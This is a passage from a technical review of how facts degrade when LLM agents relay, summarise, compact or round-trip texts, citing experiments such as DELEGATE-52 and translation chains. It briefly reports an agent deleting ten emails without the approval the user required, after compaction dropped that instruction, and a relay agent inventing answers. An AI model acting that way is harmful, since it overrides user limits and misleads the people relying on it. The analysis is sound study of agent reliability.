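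Zeng suggests that fixed fields help because every fact has a permanent place, whereas key-value labels can change with each rewriting. The experiment can't confirm this, because JSON was the only format with fixed fields and is also common in models' training data. The stability applies to mistakes too, since a wrong name that Zeng planted partway through usually survived to the end.

On question answering, JSON rose from fourth place after one hop to second after six, but on string recall it rose only from third to second. Precise prose still led JSON on question answering by 6.3 points at the sixth hop, though this lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 13.0. If each format kept losing facts at its own average rate, JSON would overtake precise prose between hops 9 and 10, which Zeng labels as an extrapolation. The same calculation with string recall puts the crossing just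 before hop 7. An engineer choosing a format for an eight-hop chain would therefore pick precise prose based on question answering but JSON based on string recall. Both calculations assume a constant rate of loss, which real chains seldom have.

The paper's headline ratio is even more sensitive to the choice of score. Zeng reports that after six hops, the spread between formats was 8.7 times as large with the weak relay as with the strong one. With string recall, the ratio is only 2.2. The weak relay's spread is about 20 to 22 points from best to worst on both scores. The ratio is larger with question answering because the strong relay's scores are all close to 1, which makes the spread in the denominator very small.

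### When each summary replaces the last

Unlike agents in many systems, Zeng's agents never had to shorten what they passed on. Ao and colleagues tested a chain whose stages did more than copy, and accuracy collapsed within five stages.

The most common case involves a single agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far, then replaces the earlier text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. If it happens repeatedly, each summary becomes the source for the next, as in a relay between agents.

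In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation and compacted it three times, with more work between rounds. Each constraint differed from common practice, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3, or Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. Averaged over five runs, the model retained 91% of the constraints after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three.

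According to Zahn and Chana, the model then carried on confidently with the common defaults. This is plausible, since a model that no longer has the figure of 7 will probably use 3. But they picked only unusual constraints, which largely determined that any change would be towards the defaults. A constraint that matched the default could have vanished from the summary without changing the model's behaviour. Their scores also record only whether a constraint was correct, partial or lost, not how often a default replaced it.

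Another result in the same paper probably understates the loss by a wide margin. Claude compressed 2,000 drug measurements into about 3,000 characters and then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly, which Zahn and Chana report as a 60% loss. If those 20 questions were typical, the summary would have held 800 measurements in fewer than four characters each, so the sample was probably unrepresentative. In a separate test with much milder compression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none correctly. Zahn and Chana are also promoting a rival system that stores facts in a database.

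*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding about constraints. In its experiment, coding agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. A judge model found that, on average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, task scores hardly depended on how early the software compacted the conversation. The agents could recover lost details of the work by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

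Salle and colleagues found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave untouched roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user wanted to approve deletions from an inbox, the summary omitted this requirement, and the agent deleted ten emails without asking. On one of the paper's test sets, no more than 28.6% of such side constraints survived.

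None of these results establishes whether repetition itself causes facts to be lost. In Zahn and Chana's experiment, the text became shorter with every round, from a ninth of the original length to a thirty-first, so the later losses could be due to having less room.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the two causes using chains of agents that played 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each agent had one attempt and then left a note of up to 300 characters for the next, which played the same game from a different starting position. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents that received a note from the designer containing them nearly always did well. Liu compared four arrangements. The table gives the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four of eight attempts, on the ten games where the chain lost most.

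| What carries over between attempts | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note, written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record, read by a new agent each time | 4.29 |
| Everything, because one agent plays all eight attempts | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower scores. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered them by about 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered them by a further 1.8, or 70% of the total loss. Liu had selected these games for their large losses, which probably exaggerates the figure, since some of the low relay scores would have been bad luck. Across all 56 games, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%. Repeated rewriting therefore did more harm than the length limit for this model. For a weaker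 model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the two did about equal harm on its ten worst games.

To see what the notes contained, Liu had a model answer a multiple-choice question about each of the 323 rules, using only the note. Each rule counted as right, wrong or absent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, and an absent rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. Once a note contained half the rules, the chain lost about 5 or 6 percentage points per hop and gained about 7. This near balance may be why the average stopped rising at 50%.

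Zeng's briefs contained all twelve facts at the start, so any fact missing later had been lost. Liu's agents had to work the rules out, so a rule missing from a note may have been lost, or no agent may have discovered it. The fact count alone doesn't show which happened. Liu therefore needed two comparisons. A single agent with a full memory showed how much there was to discover, and notes written from the full record showed that more of it could fit in a note.

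### Damaged messages that pass a check

Fact questions can be designed to show what kind of meaning has changed. *When Less is More* (2026) uses them to test for seven kinds of change in a system where one model compresses a passage into a short series of numerical vectors and another tries to rebuild the passage word for word. This system is neither an agent's working memory nor a chain of agents. The table compares two Qwen3 compressors, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, on web text at the mildest compression.

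| What the question tests | Correct, 4B | Correct, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic | 86.5% | 60.5% |
| Which people or things the passage lists | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| The exact action or state | 92.9% | 61.7% |
| How statements are linked, for example as cause and effect | 80.7% | 53.5% |
| What a word such as "it" refers to | 82.8% | 54.4% |
| Who did what to whom | 87.3% | 65.7% |
| What a qualifier such as "except" applies to | 90.4% | 61.1% |

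The larger compressor did worse on every kind of question but scored higher on BLEU (0.97 against 0.94), a standard measure of overlapping words and phrases. Part of this contrast comes from the test design. The BLEU scores cover millions of passages, while the questions cover only 449 passages, chosen after the researchers discarded those that all their Qwen compressors handled well. Answers also had to match the original wording, so some errors may be harmless paraphrases.

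The seven categories can still help an experimenter write questions about an agent chain. Most of Zeng's questions can be answered with a name, a number, or a yes or no. Such questions would reveal that two people had swapped roles, but could easily miss that an exception now applied to the wrong rule.

Software usually checks only whether a message parses. A JSON message parses if it follows the format and has all the required fields, whatever those fields contain. In Zeng's study, only 1% of the weak relay's JSON messages failed this check, although the messages had lost about a quarter of the facts by the sixth hop.

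Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, proposes measuring the evidence separately from the format. Evidence-State Reliability is the degree to which the evidence reaching a stage is complete, grounded in its sources, consistent and usable for that stage's job. Rahman tested this on a multi-stage pipeline in which the model GLM-5.2 made a decision about a consumer complaint, audited it and decided whether to escalate the case. Each of 60 cases had a clean version and three damaged ones, with details compressed away, items missing or conflicting information added. Rahman imposed this damage, so the experiment doesn't measure how much information agents lose on their own.

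At the decision stage, 51% of outputs parsed when the evidence was clean and 85% parsed when it was compressed. Recorded success fell from 51% to zero with compression, and was zero at every stage for all three kinds of damage. A dashboard that tracked only valid formatting would have shown an improvement. Rahman warns against concluding that damaged evidence makes outputs easier to parse, because the clean baseline was unusually poor and the experiment ran only once.

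The fall to zero also doesn't show that the models made worse decisions, because the measure didn't test whether any decision was right. An output counted as a success if it parsed and the model had marked its own evidence or judgement as valid. All 85 clean outputs that parsed met this standard, and none of the 385 damaged ones did. A model that noticed the gaps and refused to endorse a conclusion would have counted as a failure, even though refusing might be the best response. The audits that parsed reported a problem in every damaged case. None of the escalation outputs recorded a recovery, but Rahman didn't test a version that could retrieve the missing evidence.

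### What fact counts miss

A fact count doesn't measure emphasis or importance. In Zeng's study, the score stays the same if the ban on rolling back the database moves from the first line to the last, where a hurried reader might overlook it.

Uncertainty is difficult to count because the same statement can be a finding or a hunch. Zeng's briefs contain only definite facts. In one of Liu's chains, the notes accumulated guesses about what had ended earlier attempts. But the grades of right, wrong and absent don't capture the change when a later agent repeats a correct guess as an established rule. Detecting that change would require asking how sure the writer was or measuring the next agent's belief.

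A fixed list of questions can't detect false additions about anything outside the list, so finding them requires checking the whole message. Liu did this by giving another model the true rules and having it classify every claim in the notes. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost most, true rules made up 16% of the text, false claims 18%, and descriptions of a single game 65%. Errors seemed rare on the fact questions alone, with only 6% of rules stated wrongly in late notes across all the games. The 18% and 6% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of the text in ten games and the second is a share of the rules in all of them.

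Lost facts are hardest to count when nobody knew to ask about them. Zeng's templates produce briefs with little besides the twelve facts, whereas a real project report contains many remarks that might matter later. Liu argues that the chains failed because an agent left out an observation that meant nothing by itself, so a later agent that could have combined it with another never saw it. No list of questions written at the start would have included that observation. Liu therefore recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. An experimenter can also check that record for a fact whose importance became clear only later.

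## Experiments that send a text out and back

In a round-trip experiment, the experimenter asks a model to make a reversible change to a text, such as translating it into French, and then to undo that change. If both steps were perfect, the result should mean the same thing as the original. The experimenter can therefore compare the two texts directly, without the list of original facts needed to count how many survive.

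Researchers in machine translation have long used round trips, translating a text into another language and back, to judge translation quality. The method also suits agent chains, because each round trip should reproduce the original text. An experimenter can run several round trips in a row, starting each from the previous result, and compare every result with the same original.

### Out of English and back

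Mohamed and colleagues, whose lorry driver turned into a bus on the way through Thai, used 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words. A third came from book summaries, a third from film scripts and a third from BBC news articles published in 2024. Each text went through 100 round trips in one of three kinds of chain:

- One model and one other language. Either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B did all the translating, between English and French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai.
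- Two models and one other language. A random draw picked Llama or Mistral for each translation. These chains used only the news articles, with French or Thai.
- Several models and languages. Each round trip passed through both French and Thai before returning to English. A second version added the model Gemma-2-9B, and a third kept the original two models but added Chinese and German.

Five measures compared the wording of each English version with the original. BLEU and ROUGE-1 count shared words or phrases, chrF counts shared strings of characters, METEOR gives some credit for paraphrases, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. The sixth measure, FActScore, described earlier, is the share of claims in the English version that the original supports, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

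The table shows the average change in FActScore per round trip for the news articles when one model did all the translating.

| Other language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These figures are useful for ranking the chains, but they aren't literal rates of loss. FActScore runs from 0 to 1, so over 100 round trips it can fall by at most 0.01 per trip on average, yet several figures in the table are larger. The averaging probably gave extra weight to the early trips, when scores fell fastest.

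Mohamed and colleagues expected languages that resemble English to preserve more, and French, German and Dutch did. They suggest the cause is how much of each language the models saw in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of training data from that of resemblance well, because the languages closest to English are also common in training data. Sharing an alphabet with English is evidently not enough, since Mistral lost more through Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, than through Chinese in all three collections of texts.

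They also expected mixing two models to add distortion of its own, but the factuality scores don't support this. In Thai, the mixed chain averaged −0.035, between Llama's −0.018 and Mistral's −0.038. In French it averaged −0.007, the same as Mistral alone, although the paper describes it as slightly worse than either model. A smaller test, in which the models rephrased 30 news articles in English instead of translating them, supports the hypothesis better. The chains that mixed models drifted faster, and the chain with all three models drifted fastest.

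In the chains with several languages, the original text supported few of the claims that remained after ten round trips: 6.3% with French and Thai, 7.5% with Gemma added, and 5.4% with four languages. By the hundredth trip, all three figures were 4%. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that adding languages speeds up the loss. However, the average changes were −0.036, −0.034 and −0.038, each with a standard error of about 0.02, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The four-language chain also makes five translations per round trip, while the others make three, so a faster fall per trip doesn't mean that each translation did more harm.

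Two further tests used Llama on 30 news articles. The first varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, in chains that went through French. At a temperature of almost zero, factuality fell during the first two round trips and then held steady. At 1.0, the highest setting tested, it kept falling. A model with almost no randomness translates the same text the same way each time, so once a round trip returns the text it started from, every later one will too. The plateau means the text has stopped changing, with any errors from the first two trips still in it.

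The second test varied how strict the instruction was. The loosest version asked only for a translation, the standard one also asked the model to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest forbade it to add, omit or modify any detail. Stricter instructions preserved more, which fits Zeng's finding that prose written under instructions to keep every fact exact outlasted free prose. Mohamed and colleagues present both results as graphs without exact figures. Their models had seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates of loss are weak evidence of how current large models would perform.

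### Edits paired with their inverses

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) extended round trips from translation to office work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

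Every task consists of an edit and its inverse. In one accounting example, a model splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. Each step runs in a new session, where the model sees only the documents and the instruction. The document therefore passes through the sessions like a message through a relay, with each edit as one hop.

The score after $k$ edits is

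$$RS@k=\mathrm{sim}(s,\hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k/2$ round trips, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity measure for each domain. A program first converts each version of the document into structured data. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients with their quantities, the steps and the tips. A second function then compares the two versions, giving ingredients and steps 40% of the weight each and tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms or listing the ingredients in another order does not.

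General-purpose measures agreed poorly with the parsers. The best of them, GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the parser scores among documents of roughly the right length. Laban and colleagues conclude that general measures miss important errors. Some of the disagreement could come from faults in the parsers, because the comparison treats their scores as correct.

In the main experiment, 19 models each carried out ten round trips, or 20 edits, per environment. The table gives six models' average scores as percentages. The last column shows how many runs lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

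| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a fall of 10+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. These are points on a weighted score, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Results varied greatly by domain. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models met this standard, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

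The score after one round trip was a poor predictor of the score after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after the first, but Kimi finished 16 points ahead. Compounding the first loss was also inaccurate. If Kimi had kept 91.1% of its score on every round trip, it would have ended at 39%, but it ended at 64%.

Part of the slowdown may come from repetition. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks were used twice. In a separate test with one environment per domain, GPT 5.4 ended at about 87% when it repeated a single task ten times and at 67% when it rotated through different tasks. A model that makes the same change repeatedly tends to settle into a stable cycle, as Llama did at low temperature. The translation chains with one model and one language also repeat a single change, so they may understate the damage from a workflow with varied steps.

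GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91% with documents of 1,000 tokens to 60% with documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse, by about 6 points on average, although the setup was basic and the strongest model, GPT 5.4, lost only 3.

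The newest models in the study date from about March 2026. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published by the same researchers that May, reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models. That range matches the five best models in the original experiment, and the note adds no scores for newer models. The 25% figure could soon be out of date, because the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, 16 months later.

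### Rare errors that do most of the damage

The average scores fall smoothly, but scores in individual runs fall unevenly. Laban and colleagues call a fall of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical error. For the three leading models, critical errors account for 81% to 86% of all points lost.

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 edits without a critical error in about 62% of runs. Critical errors lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs. Since only 38% of runs had any, the affected runs must have lost about 50 points each, while smaller errors lowered the score by about 3 points per run. Few documents therefore scored near the average of 81%, since most came back nearly intact and some badly damaged. The two-hop example in the theory section had the same pattern, with one run in ten causing most of the expected loss.

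The type of damage also varied with model strength. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or ingredients, before and after the edits. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the lost score to corruption, meaning content that was present but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Corruption may be harder for users to notice than deletion, because a wrong amount doesn't make a ledger shorter and takes a line-by-line check to find.

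This method can undercount deletions, because an invented ledger entry can offset a dropped one in the total, and the loss is then counted as corruption. In a second analysis, Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures by type. Deletions made up 35% of failures across all models, ranging from 28% to 43% for individual models.

### Errors that a round trip can hide

Suppose a project report gives a budget of $50,000, and a model must convert it to euros at a stated rate of 0.90 and then back to dollars. If the model mistakenly uses 0.80 both times, the euro version says €40,000 instead of €45,000, but the dollar figure comes back as exactly $50,000. The errors cancel, so the round trip scores perfectly even though the euro budget is wrong. Errors can also compound. If each conversion inflates the result by 10%, the budget comes back as $60,500, which is 21% too high.

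Laban and colleagues argue that errors made on the way out are unlikely to cancel on the way back, because models' errors are partly random. They also report finding real damage in the low-scoring documents they inspected, but errors that cancel produce high scores, so they couldn't have found those errors this way. Consistent mistakes, such as a wrong exchange rate or a mistranslated technical term, are the most likely to cancel when one model handles both directions. Chains that mix models could expose more of these mistakes, so they might score worse than single-model chains even if the individual translations were no worse.

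The benchmark's results show that scores sometimes recover. GPT 5.4's drops in score added up to 32.7 points per run, but its average final score was 28.5 points below perfect, so it regained about 4 points in later round trips. A later edit can repair earlier damage, as when merging a ledger in date order would fix entries that a previous edit had left out of order. The scores show recovery between round trips, but not errors that cancel out within a single round trip.

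A model could also get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts at the task, so the models rarely skipped an edit entirely. However, 16.7% of the edits were only partial. A partial edit is usually easier to undo than a complete one, so the scores probably somewhat overstate how well the models edit.

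Some edits can't be undone from the edited text alone. If a model sorts the sections of a report alphabetically, the new version no longer contains the original order. Laban and colleagues have the model save the order in a separate file, which makes the task reversible but adds a record that real users might never request. They had to leave out edits meant to discard content, so DELEGATE-52 can't test the summarising that caused heavy losses in the compaction experiments.

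Translation has the same problem on a smaller scale. The French phrase *sa voiture* can mean "his car" or "her car". If the rest of the text doesn't make clear whose car it is, even a perfect translator may choose the wrong one when translating back into English. The French would be correct and the English reasonable, but the round-trip test would still count an error. Some of what Mohamed and colleagues measured may therefore be a property of the languages. One-way tests avoid this problem by checking the edited document directly, but they require a check to be written for every task. *DocOps* (2026) does this for agents that edit documents, and found that they often completed a local edit but broke formulas, styles or heading levels elsewhere. This kind of damage therefore also occurs when models aren't asked to undo their work.

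Finally, a round trip can't show where a loss happened. A score of 90% could mean that each direction kept about 95%, or that the outbound translation kept everything and the return kept 90%. The first case calls for a better model throughout, and the second for a fix to one step. An engineer could investigate by having several models translate the same French version back into English. An error that appeared in every result would probably have come from the French.

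### Evidence from systems in use

Researchers designed the translation chains and DELEGATE-52 as experiments, and neither used records of deployed chains. Laban and colleagues note that logs of real use contain private information and that few organisations have them at scale. Microsoft Research describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and points out that production systems can add verification, specialised tools and human review. The 25% loss is therefore not an estimate of how much content deployed systems corrupt.

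Salle and colleagues studied real coding sessions, but in those sessions a summary replaced one agent's own history, so their result doesn't give the rate at which information is lost between agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced faults between agents, but only in failed runs, and didn't measure how much information changed.

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, tested a prototype in which one agent interviews the author of a scientific paper, a second turns the transcript into structured notes, and a third answers reviewers' questions from the notes. In trials based on five published computer science papers, with an expert playing the author, human evaluators rated the notes 85–90% accurate on abstracts and main contributions but only 60–70% accurate on detailed methods and statistical results. The notes could reduce a stated accuracy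 of 94.3% to "high accuracy". When the second agent processed one transcript ten times at various temperatures, a limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten sets of notes.

The third agent added errors of its own. It answered 82% of answerable questions accurately, and when the notes didn't contain the answer, it invented one 31% of the time. Rafi and colleagues report that information was lost or distorted at both handovers, but they don't give a separate figure for each. Their percentages are rough because they tested five papers and 50 questions.

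Logs from a deployed chain could fill that gap, because they can hold every intermediate message, which would let a researcher find the hop where a fact changed. A round trip would be of little use here, since real workflows seldom include a step that undoes the previous one. The researcher would instead have to write questions based on the first message in each log, as Zeng did for synthetic briefs, and decide which missing facts the agents had good reason to leave out.

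## Experiments that compare texts along a chain

An engineer with logs from a deployed chain may have thousands of messages but no list of the facts they should contain. A program can still compare the messages directly, either by calculating how similar a later message is to an earlier one or by scoring every message for a property such as length and tracking it from hop to hop. These measures take little compute and work on any text, but the information can survive a large change in the text or be ruined by a tiny one.

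### Similarity scores and word counts

The most common measure uses embeddings, the numerical vectors behind the similarity scores in earlier sections. The model that produces them has learned to place texts with related meanings close together. To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, experimenters usually calculate their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

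which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simpler approach is to count how often each word appears in a text and divide by the total number of words. This gives a probability distribution over words, so the divergences from the theory section apply. Jensen–Shannon is convenient because two texts nearly always contain some different words, which would make KL infinite unless the experimenter gave missing words a small floor value. Word counts ignore order, so "Ruiz reports to Chen" and "Chen reports to Ruiz" have a divergence of zero.

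Suppose an agent at a clinic writes "Take 5 mg each morning with food." The table shows three messages the next agent might write, with scores calculated from the word counts alone.

| Next message | What changed | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg each morning with food. | The dose | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Do not take 5 mg each morning with food. | The instruction is reversed | 0.88 | 0.08 |
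| Have a 5 mg dose at breakfast every day. | Only the wording | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The two dangerous errors score well because most of the words are still there, while the harmless rewording scores worst. Errors like these are even harder to detect in longer messages. Changing one number in a 200-word message gives a divergence of only about 0.003, when the maximum is 0.693.

Embeddings should handle the rewording much better, because a model can learn that "each morning with food" and "at breakfast every day" mean nearly the same thing. They are less dependable for the other two messages. An embedding represents the whole text, and an instruction to take 50 mg has the same topic, grammar and setting as an instruction to take 5 mg. Cosine similarity gives no extra weight to the one word that matters for the patient's safety. A change of style can also lower the score, so a relay that turns prose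 into a list may score lower than one that drops a "not".

Two unrelated news articles can have a similarity score well above zero just because both are news articles, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of the meaning survived. Experimenters can find the realistic minimum score by comparing each final message with the originals from other chains. They can also edit some messages on purpose, changing a dose in one and rewording another, to see how much each edit changes the score.

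### Where repeated rewriting leads

Similarity to the original shows how far a text has moved, but not whether different texts are moving towards the same place. Perez and colleagues studied this with their three tasks of rephrasing, taking inspiration from and continuing a text. Every agent in a chain had the same task, and the chains ran for 50 hops with each of six models. At every hop, software scored four properties:

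- toxicity, the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful, according to a trained classifier
- positivity, a sentiment score from −1 to 1
- difficulty, which the Gunning-Fog index estimates in years of schooling from sentence length and the share of hard words
- length in characters

They call the value towards which texts move an attractor, a term from research on how human culture changes. To find one, they take all the chains for one model and task and fit a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 hops, $x_{50}$, from its value in the original text, $x_0$:

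$$x_{50}=I+s\,x_0.$$

A slope $s$ of 0 means that the starting value makes no difference to the result. The closer the slope is to 1, the more of the original differences between texts remain. The attractor's strength is therefore $1-s$. Its position is the value that the line predicts will stay the same, which comes from solving $x=I+s\,x$:

$$x^*=\frac{I}{1-s}.$$

In an invented example, three texts with difficulty scores of 6, 12 and 18 score 9.6, 10.8 and 12.0 after 50 hops. The range has shrunk from 12 points to 2.4, so the slope is 0.2 and the strength is 0.8. The intercept $I$ is $9.6-0.2\times6=8.4$, and the position is $8.4/0.8=10.5$. Another 50 hops should again reduce each text's distance from 10.5 to a fifth of its previous value.

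| Difficulty at the start | After 50 hops | Predicted after 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 12.0 | 10.8 |

In the experiment, the fitted line implied convergence for every combination of model, task and property. As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten hops alone, compared them with the texts at hop 50, and judged by eye that the match was good enough.

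The strength depends on the length of the chain. If every hop closes 3% of the remaining distance to the attractor, the calculated strength is 0.26 after 10 hops and 0.78 after 50. The chains in this study all had the same length, so their strengths can be compared with each other, but not with those from shorter or longer chains.

Texts can end up different from one another even when the strength is high. If half of all chains finished at a positivity of 0.9 and the other half at −0.9, whatever their starting texts, the slope would be 0 and the strength 1. The calculated position would also be 0, although no text finished near it. Something similar may have affected the results for the two Llama models, whose positivity scores split into two groups over the course of the chains, a pattern that a single position describes badly.

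### Which properties and tasks showed the strongest pull

Looser tasks produced stronger attraction, with continuation the strongest and rephrasing the weakest, partly because of how the tasks work. An agent asked to continue a story can pass on only the new part, so the original may be gone after one hop. In separate tests, Perez and colleagues varied only the amount of freedom in the instruction and confirmed that more freedom led to stronger attraction. Raising the temperature strengthened attraction in the two stricter tasks but not in the continuation task.

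Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its scores quickly concentrated near zero. This can be a serious distortion in a relay, for instance if an agent softens a threat quoted in a complaint it passes on, although chatbot developers would probably welcome lower toxicity.

The other properties varied more between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. These end points depend partly on training. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow instructions, and found that it lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty.

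A test of only one hop would have missed much of this. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic texts than Llama3-8B at the first hop, but by the ninth, Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Difficulty scores also changed little at the first hop, then changed dramatically over later ones.

None of the four scores measures content. A recipe and a court report could get the same scores, so a chain that turned one into the other could appear to have changed nothing. The experiment therefore measures how the chain changes style and tone, and a fact count would be needed to show what happened to the information.

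The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their attractor positions and strengths probably don't apply to current models. But convergence also appears with a newer model. The method above, applied to the sweetener texts that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran through Gemini 3.0 Flash, gives an attractor at about 4.4 on the assertiveness scale, with a strength close to 1.

### The dispute over the rumour chain

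How much a text changes also depends on what the prompt asks for, and researchers have disagreed about what a fair prompt would be. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated the spread of a rumour by sending ten short stories through chains of 15 agents, ten times each. Each agent passed on the message it received in its own words.

The experiment then used three methods to judge whether a story had changed. The first counted a story as distorted if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's was below 0.74. For the other two, two language models and a group of people each judged whether the two versions conveyed the same information.

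| Judge | Distorted with GPT-3.5 | Distorted with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity below 0.74 | 75.8% | 0% |
| Language models | 37.4% | 0.07% |
| People | 45.5% | 9.5% |

The embedding score indicated much more distortion than the human judges found for GPT-3.5, and less than they found for GPT-4. Changing the threshold can't correct both errors. Lowering it would bring the GPT-3.5 figure closer to the human one but leave GPT-4 at zero, and raising it could bring the GPT-4 figure closer but would make the GPT-3.5 error worse. The two models probably changed the stories in different ways. Perhaps GPT-3.5 reworded more, while GPT-4 made fewer changes that affected the meaning more. The published percentages aren't enough to confirm this.

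Liu and colleagues concluded that language models transmit messages somewhat more accurately than people do, but still distort them somewhat. They also found that the models' messages usually grew longer, whereas people's retellings get shorter.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) challenged this conclusion in an audit of studies that simulate human societies with language models. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Minimal control means researchers shouldn't instruct agents to show the behaviour under study. The rumour-chain prompt had told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", and Zhou and colleagues argued that this instruction could explain the accuracy.

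One experiment re-ran the 15-agent chain with GPT-3.5 under three conditions. One condition kept the original instruction, one removed the request for accuracy, and one told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Each condition had 100 chains, five for each of 20 texts. The outcome measure was the cosine similarity between each message and the original text.

According to the audit's September 2026 version, messages stayed closer to the original with the accuracy instruction than without it, with a coefficient of 0.011 (P < 0.0001). In the statistical model, the instruction can affect both the overall level of similarity and its change per hop, and the practical size of the effect depends on which of these the coefficient describes. A difference of 0.011 per hop would add up to about 0.15 by the end of the chain, while a constant difference of 0.011 would hardly matter.

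The comparison between giving no accuracy instruction and giving a reversed one produced a coefficient of 0.044 (P = 0.079), which is not clear evidence of a difference but doesn't prove that the two conditions are the same. The same 20 texts went through every condition, but the statistical model doesn't pair them. A text-by-text comparison might have detected a smaller effect.

It would be surprising if telling GPT-3.5 to be inaccurate really made no difference. The model may have largely ignored the instruction, or it may have followed it in ways that barely change the embeddings, such as by altering a name or a date and leaving the rest of the story alone. A fact count on the same messages would help distinguish these explanations.

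The re-run shows that the wording of the prompt affected GPT-3.5, which agrees with the translation chains, where stricter instructions preserved more. However, GPT-3.5 had already done badly in the original experiment, even with the accuracy instruction. The evidence for faithful transmission came from GPT-4, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test in this chain. It is therefore still unclear whether GPT-4 would have been equally faithful without the instruction, and whether language-model agents corrupt messages more by default than researchers had assumed, as Zhou and colleagues claim.

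The two teams also had different uses in mind. A request for accuracy would spoil an experiment on whether agents spread rumours as people do, because few people receive such a request before they gossip. An engineer building a relay would include the request by default and want to measure the chain with it in place. An early version of the audit listed the study by Perez and colleagues as breaking all six principles. The 2026 version states that the principles don't apply to research on how machine collectives behave in their own right, which seems the better way to read a study of attractors.

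### What survives when agents select

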